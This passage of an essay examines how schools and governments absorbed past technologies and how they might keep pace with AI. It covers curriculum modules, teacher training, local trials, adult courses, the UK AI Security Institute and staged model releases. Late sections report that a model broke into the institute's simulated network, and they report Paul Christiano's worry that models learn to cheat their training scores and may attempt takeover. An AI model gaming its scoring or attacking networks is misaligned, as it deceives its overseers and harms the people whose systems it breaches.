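The exception for younger children has some support. Vanderbilt University (2008) describes an experiment in which some third graders worked out multiplication problems for one class period while others read the answers from a calculator, and then all of them took a test. Using the calculator made no difference to pupils who already had some skill at multiplying, but weaker pupils did worse after using one. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching* recommends that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day, and that secondary pupils use them more often and learn when not to.

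So the teachers of 1979 were partly right. Most thought children should master the four basic operations before using calculators, and the Vanderbilt result suggests that pupils do need some skill first. But 43% expected calculators to make pupils worse at arithmetic, and for most pupils that did not happen.

### Why calculators were easier to absorb

Teachers were no better prepared for calculators than for New Math. Most of the teachers the Missouri researchers interviewed did not know what calculators could be used to teach, and the researchers called for training and teaching materials. Poor training therefore can't be the whole reason New Math failed. Poor training seems to do the most damage when teachers have to learn new subject matter, as they did with sets and base eight. Calculators did not change arithmetic, and any teacher could check an answer.

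The graphing calculator also changed little over time. Everill describes how Texas Instruments, which was not the first to sell one, won over schools by working with teachers and textbook companies. The company found that teachers did not want new features every year, because they had to rewrite their lessons each time. Its TI-84 Plus has changed little since 2004, and it suits exams because it can't reach the internet or run a chatbot.

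A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which calculation to do. In the 1970s, most 13-year-olds gave the wrong answer when asked how long a 275-mile drive takes at 50 miles an hour. A calculator gives the answer, 5.5 hours, only to a pupil who knows to divide 275 by 50. A chatbot takes the question as printed and returns the answer with the working, so the pupil doesn't have to understand the problem. The old compromise, in which pupils learn the basics and then let the machine do the long sums, is much harder to reach when the machine can also do the reasoning.

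The calculator shows that schools can absorb a technology without lasting damage even if they did not ask for it. But they needed about twenty years, under easier conditions than they face with AI.

### How fast AI will spread

A twenty-year delay in adopting calculators did little harm because arithmetic didn't change between 1976 and 1994. Whether the same delay would be harmful with AI depends partly on how quickly AI changes work and daily life, and researchers disagree about how quickly that will happen.

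The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect society to take decades to absorb AI. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects. They separate the process into several steps, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms choose to use them, and organisations, laws and habits change to fit. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a better model does not immediately change how a hospital or school works.

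Their November 2026 position, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), gives more weight to AI's abilities. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

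In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that nearly all of them were too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, were among the furthest behind, while AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the typical AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open math problem like the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Forecasts over a shorter period were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions for several tests were close, though they were 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test.

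Most of Todd's evidence concerns what AI can do, so it does not refute an argument about how quickly institutions change. His figures on use fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well. Forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. AI companies' revenue also grew faster than expected. But Todd agrees that, as most forecasters predicted, AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or total employment. These totals can hide narrower changes, such as the fall in young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

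The two sides disagree mainly about whether better AI can remove the obstacles that slow its own spread. In the case of Japan's programming lessons, AI could probably have drafted the standards and textbooks in days and might have helped train the teachers, which would have shortened the preparation. It could not have shortened the time that the first pupils then spent on the course before the exam. It also could not easily have replaced the consultation, since the point of consulting people is to get their agreement.

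New Math, the computer courses and the calculator cannot help predict what AI will be able to do. They are little guide to private use, except that families may buy a useful machine years before schools know what to do with it. They are most informative about the last step, in which an institution changes its own work, and there they support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

Recent evidence from schools supports this. Education leaders interviewed for *Getting Beyond the Lightbulb Stage* (2026), by CRPE, an American research centre on school reform, said that schools and districts rarely build AI into how they work. Several complained that companies were redesigning themselves around AI while schools were still debating whether to allow chatbots. They may overestimate the companies' progress, since the redesigning has so far had little visible effect on economic output.

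## What could help public institutions keep pace with AI?

Schools and public agencies can change some of the habits that made earlier campaigns late or left them teaching outdated skills. Each of the six measures below addresses a failure in those campaigns. Much of the evidence for these measures comes from other subjects because AI is so new.

| Measure | Past failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
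| Keep lasting knowledge in the core and put tools in short modules | Courses tied to BASIC, then to office software | A permanent team to rewrite the modules, and teachers' time to relearn them |
| Train teachers before lessons become compulsory | New Math reached elementary schools before their teachers had learned it | Paying for cover while teachers are out of class |
| Test lessons locally with comparison groups | Logo and the web-page checklist spread before anyone had tested them | Teachers' time and help with the statistics |
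| Reach adults through employers, libraries and broadcasters | Parents who could not help with homework, and skills taught years before anyone needed them | Courses, staff and airtime |
| Employ technical experts in government | Officials who relied on manufacturers' promises | Specialist salaries and computing |
| Stage the release of new AI | Rules that arrived years after the technology | Benefits that come later |

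### A small core and modules that expire

Under the first measure, a legislature or ministry would require schools to teach a few things that should last, such as estimating an answer, checking a claim against an independent source and knowing roughly how a model learns from data. Lessons on particular products would go into short modules that an education department could rewrite every summer. The EU AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the Act's computing threshold without a new law.

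The half-life model supports this split because tool skills lose most of their value while officials deliberate, whereas lasting skills lose little. Software companies already treat knowledge of their products as short-lived. Microsoft, for example, lets many of its professional certificates expire after a year unless the holder passes a free online test.

The Indian Community School in Wisconsin, where young children sort buttons to learn about training data, shows what a core might contain for older pupils. According to Morales, middle school pupils there study privacy, control over a community's data and the environmental costs of data centres. They investigate questions that new models won't make obsolete, such as why developers choose certain sites in Wisconsin for them, who benefits and whether Native nations had a real say.

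Morales also describes the problem that modules are meant to solve. Companies often update or replace a tool before the school approves the policy she and her colleagues wrote for it. A rule about how students use AI, such as "no AI help on this essay unless the teacher allows it", would last longer than a list of approved chatbots.

The main objection is that a broad core can become empty, as England's 1990 computing requirements did. A core therefore needs sample lessons and exam questions as well as aims. If no exam covers the modules, busy teachers will skip them, and if the department can't afford to write them, AI companies will offer to. Teachers may also dislike relearning part of their course every year, as Texas Instruments found when it considered adding new features to its calculators annually.

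Even yearly revision may be too slow when AI changes within weeks. Officials can also misjudge what will last, and a mistake in the core takes years to remove, which is a good reason to keep the core small.

### Training teachers before the mandate

Governments usually announce the date of the first compulsory lesson and then try to train enough teachers in time. They could instead make lessons compulsory in a district only after, say, 80% of its teachers have finished a course. When France introduced its new mathematics, it opened its first teacher-training institutes in the same year the lessons began.

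In 2007 Kwang Suk Yoon and colleagues screened more than 1,300 American studies of teacher training and found only nine that met strict standards of evidence, all of them about elementary teachers. Courses of 14 hours or less made no significant difference to pupils' results, while longer ones generally helped. This suggests that a single workshop, probably the most common form of AI training, is too short to make much difference.

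Long training courses for teachers can fail too. Michael Garet and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 12 American districts, offering seventh-grade mathematics teachers dozens of hours of training on fractions, decimals and percentages. After two years, neither the teachers' knowledge nor their pupils' scores had improved significantly. Coaching, in which an expert watches a teacher's lessons and discusses them afterwards, has worked better. Matthew Kraft, David Blazar and Dylan Hogan pooled 60 studies in 2018 and found that it raised pupils' test scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were much smaller in large programmes, probably because good coaches are scarce.

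A rough calculation suggests money is not the biggest obstacle. The United States has about 3.2 million public school teachers. If a substitute costs $200 a day, releasing each teacher for three days would cost about $1.9 billion, roughly 0.2% of what the country spends on public schools in a year. Three days would allow about 21 hours of training, more than the 14 hours that made no significant difference in Yoon's review. This estimate excludes the cost of trainers, and many districts already struggle to find substitutes.

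It makes sense to include elementary teachers even where young pupils may not use chatbots, because these teachers have to answer parents' questions. The lessons that suit their pupils, such as the button exercise, need little knowledge of any product, so what the teachers learn should stay useful longer than a high school teacher's course on the latest tools.

A rule that makes pupils wait for trained teachers could leave them without guidance for years, even though they already use AI for homework. Teachers may also put off training until they have to teach the subject. A district could deal with both problems by immediately setting a few plain rules about AI in homework and publishing a deadline for teachers to finish their training.

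### Reich's "local science"

Justin Reich thinks schools cannot wait for academics to find out which AI lessons work. Peer review takes a long time, he told MIT News, and the results are not always in a form that teachers can use. He proposes "local science", in which teachers treat their own lessons as experiments and look hard for evidence that the lessons helped.

In Make It Mindful's *Justin Reich (MIT) on “local science,” AI hype cycles*, Reich describes the steps of local science. The teacher first tells the class that her approach is a guess and that better advice may come in a few years. She then takes an assignment she has long set, such as a laboratory report on cell division, and compares reports from before and after pupils began using AI. If the newer reports look better, she checks whether the pupils can still do the work without AI. Finally, she tells her colleagues what she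 found.

Reich suggests that teachers with no old assignments for comparison talk to students and read their work with other teachers. In one method, a group discusses a piece of work while the teacher who assigned it stays quiet, and everyone assumes that the student was trying to learn. One of Reich's students said that revising an essay he had written with AI was much harder than revising one he had written himself, but another, who was working in a second language, would not have taken the course without AI.

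Testing pupils without AI, some time after they have used it, would fill a gap in the research. *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, a Stanford review, found that many studies test pupils while they still have the AI or soon afterwards, so the results can't show whether the learning lasts. Most of the studies that can establish cause and effect cover mathematics and computer science.

Comparing old work with new is a weak test, though, because this year's class may be stronger and old work from after 2022 may include essays that ChatGPT wrote. A comparison group taught at the same time is better, but one teacher has too few pupils to detect a typical effect. With n pupils in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations. For two classes of 25 that is 0.79, larger than the effect of almost any lesson. Detecting an effect of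 0.2 would take about 400 pupils, or sixteen classes, in each group, and somewhat more because classmates share a teacher and tend to resemble one another.

A district could run a randomised trial if its schools agreed on one lesson and one test. It could choose half the classes at random to have the lesson in autumn, test all the classes, and then give the lesson to the rest in spring. Every child would get the lesson, so even the Lamplighter School in Dallas, which refused to keep a control group away from Logo, might have accepted this design.

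Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) examined 141 large randomised trials in Britain and the United States, involving more than a million pupils, and found an average gain of only 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting a gain that small would take about 4,400 pupils in each group. A district trial can therefore detect a lesson that does serious harm or one that works unusually well, but it usually can't show whether an average lesson helps.

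Local testing also takes time from teachers who have little to spare. Reich himself thinks schools already try to do too much and often improve by doing less. Teachers are more likely to tell colleagues about a success than a failure, so a district would have to publish every result.

### Reaching adults

Campaigns that work only through schools miss most of the people a new technology affects. In the early 2000s, Estonian banks and telephone companies paid for *Vaata Maailma* ("Look at the World"), which gave about 100,000 people, a tenth of the country's adults, a short free course in using a computer and the internet. The banks had a reason to pay because they gained customers who could bank online.

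Employers are well placed to teach tool skills because they can do it just before a worker needs them. Most people who used computers at work in 1985 learned that way. Broadcasters can reach adults who are not in work, as the BBC did in 1982, and can change a programme within weeks. Libraries can provide a person to answer questions, which a broadcast can't.

Britain's current AI training programme relies mainly on employers and short online courses. In June 2025 the government and a group of technology companies promised to train 7.5 million workers by 2030, and in January 2026 ministers raised the target to 10 million. The courses are free to any adult, and some take less than twenty minutes. Ministers reported a million completed courses in the first seven months. At that rate, people would complete about 9.4 million courses by the end of 2030, but one person can complete several, and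 the number of completions doesn't show whether anyone works differently afterwards.

Randomised trials in the United States suggest that more demanding courses can improve people's prospects. Several trials tested programmes that screen low-paid applicants, train them for jobs in one growing industry and help them find work there. Participants' earnings rose by more than a tenth. These programmes last weeks or months and cost thousands of dollars a person, so providing them for ten million people would cost a government far more than providing an online video.

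England has already had one expensive failure with mass adult training, the individual learning accounts it introduced in September 2000 to subsidise courses that adults chose. It closed the scheme fourteen months later because of fraud by training providers, and the National Audit Office estimated the losses at £97 million. Ministers had wanted to attract new providers quickly and had done little to check them.

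Voluntary courses also tend to attract people who already have a good education. OECD surveys have repeatedly found that adults with the weakest skills are the least likely to take any training. A public programme could pay for lessons that AI companies are unlikely to offer, such as when not to use AI. The British government has at least started to study what workers will need. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and how the country should prepare.

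### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can sometimes move quickly. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, ministers announced a taskforce with £100 million to spend. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, they turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the institute's parent department, described recent advances in AI as "impactful, rapid, and unpredictable" in the founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*.

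The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, about £1 per UK resident, according to its *About* page. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it. Its staff study what advanced AI models can do and how they might cause harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

Hiring these people meant changing how the civil service recruits. The law normally requires open competition for civil service jobs, but AI companies often take someone from application to first day in a week. In 2024 the institute took the problem to the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring and describes the case in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The law lets the Commission make exceptions, and it tried a new kind, called a class approval. This let the institute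 hire a small number of people for certain types of role without separate approval for each appointment, as long as every candidate went through technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on how it used the exceptions, and the Commission then allowed it more. Other public bodies now use the same approach.

The AI Security Institute asks candidates for technical jobs for a CV and a short statement, then gives them one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, according to its *Careers* page. It can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and adds a "technical talent allowance" to the basic civil service salary, but it still pays less than the companies do. Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI* advertised the top job at between £100,000 and £162,500. Lower pay may make it hard to keep people. The chief scientist and the research director quoted on the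 careers page no longer hold those posts, though people leave for many reasons.

The institute usually tests a company's model before the public can use it, and by July 2026 it had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models (DSIT, 2026). It can publish results soon after a release, probably faster than a school system could review the model. On 1 December 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network.

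The speed depends on goodwill, because no law makes companies hand over their models. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American agencies had checked them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). On 12 October The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision.

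The interruption lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, and want it to develop work that does not depend on such access. For example, the institute could set standards for private firms that test AI, and the national accreditation service would then certify those firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against spreading the technical staff too thinly.

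Other critics doubt that voluntary testing protects the public. The institute can report a danger but can't forbid a release. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that the institute's early testing had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach.

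Testing is also becoming more expensive. The institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, because an AI may succeed with a larger computing budget where it failed with a small one (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). Government reorganisation could also slow the institute down. When ministers merged its department into a larger one in 2026, Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that the change would take 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported.

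Most public bodies would find the institute hard to copy. It was new and small, it had ministers' attention, and it didn't need thousands of school boards to agree. But an education department could use its hiring method and employ a few people who can test the products companies sell. Such people might have helped Los Angeles before it bought its chatbot, Ed. Utah has made a modest start with one state official for AI in schools, but he has mostly trained teachers.

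### Staging the release of new models

Companies can also release a powerful model to a few users first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a small group of partners through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI has a comparable program called Daybreak.

An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) and a CNBC report, *The Trump administration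 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), describe how the administration was also deciding by mid-July which companies could use new models first. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but in October the legal analysis publication Lawfare called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

The strongest evidence for staged release comes from computer security. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, so a month's head start may prevent attacks. A month would do almost nothing for schools, where curriculum reforms can take most of a decade.

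A longer pause would help only if institutions finished their work in time, and the bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act did not finish theirs in time. A pause also makes everyone wait longer for a useful model and lets the government decide who gets it first, which could favour politically connected firms. A rival may release a similar model in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when nobody controls who has the models.

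Schools could use a cheaper kind of staged release that doesn't require control over the most advanced models. A district's contract could require a company to keep new AI features switched off until the next school year and to give notice of any change. This would have been useful in November, when Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Only a large district or a group of states could expect Google to sign such a contract.

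### What should come first?

These measures compete for money and political attention, and people who study AI disagree about which matters most. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give priority to institutional reform and to resilience, by which they mean society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They think making AI models behave safely is only one of many defences, and that resilience is the most neglected.

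Their approach lets public bodies become more resilient without predicting what the next model will do. A school that holds its important exams on paper, under supervision, does not need to know how well a chatbot writes essays. But resilience is a broad goal, and a minister would need a much more detailed plan to decide whether to spend the next million on exam halls, teachers or software testers.

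Kapoor and his co-authors also criticise people who treat present institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. They write that slowing change can gain valuable time, but that protecting existing arrangements for their own sake gets in the way of progress, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They would respond to slow clinical trials by asking whether drug testing could be made faster. The equivalent in education would be to ask why a curriculum review has to take eight years.

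Some researchers think eight years is far too long a planning period. Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to cheat the scoring. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, recounts that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks both this alarm and the industry's utopian promises rest on misleading metaphors that distract lawmakers.

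Christiano's forecast, though not about schools, would make most school reform irrelevant. A pupil who starts high school in 2027 will graduate in 2031. If the forecast is right, government testing of models and control over their release matter far more than any curriculum, because they can have an effect within months. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, took the same view in September when he called for governments to "pace the frontier", which meant asking for limits on his own industry.

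Even on Christiano's view, it would be a mistake to stop training teachers. He described a high risk, not a certainty, so today's pupils have a good chance of having careers to prepare for. Teacher trainers also can't do much to make AI models safe, and paying them takes little money from the people who can. Political attention is scarcer, and a legislature that uses its one AI debate of the year to discuss homework may not get round to giving a testing institute legal powers.

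Evidence on whether AI can do open-ended research without people would help decide between these views. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat their test of AI-written research papers as models improve. If the models succeed, the fast progress without human help that worries Christiano would be more likely. But a hospital or school would still have to change how it works before it could use the results.

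Others worry more about adopting AI too slowly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) said the main bottleneck was now "the limited and slow adoption of AI", especially in large, established organisations, rather than the models. It singled out health care, where it blamed slow adoption on distrust, complicated rules and unclear standards, and proposed places where companies could test AI under lighter regulation. The harm from slow adoption is easy to miss because nobody counts the patients whom an unused tool would have helped. It is clearest where a tool's results can be measured quickly, which is often possible with medical software but rarely with a new school subject, as the history of Logo shows.

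Sinha reports that President Trump made a blunter case to the United Nations in September 2026, saying that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. Fear of losing a race to Japan also helped start the computer courses of the 1980s. American companies dominated personal computing and the internet in the 1990s, even though most pupils tested in 1986 had never written a program.
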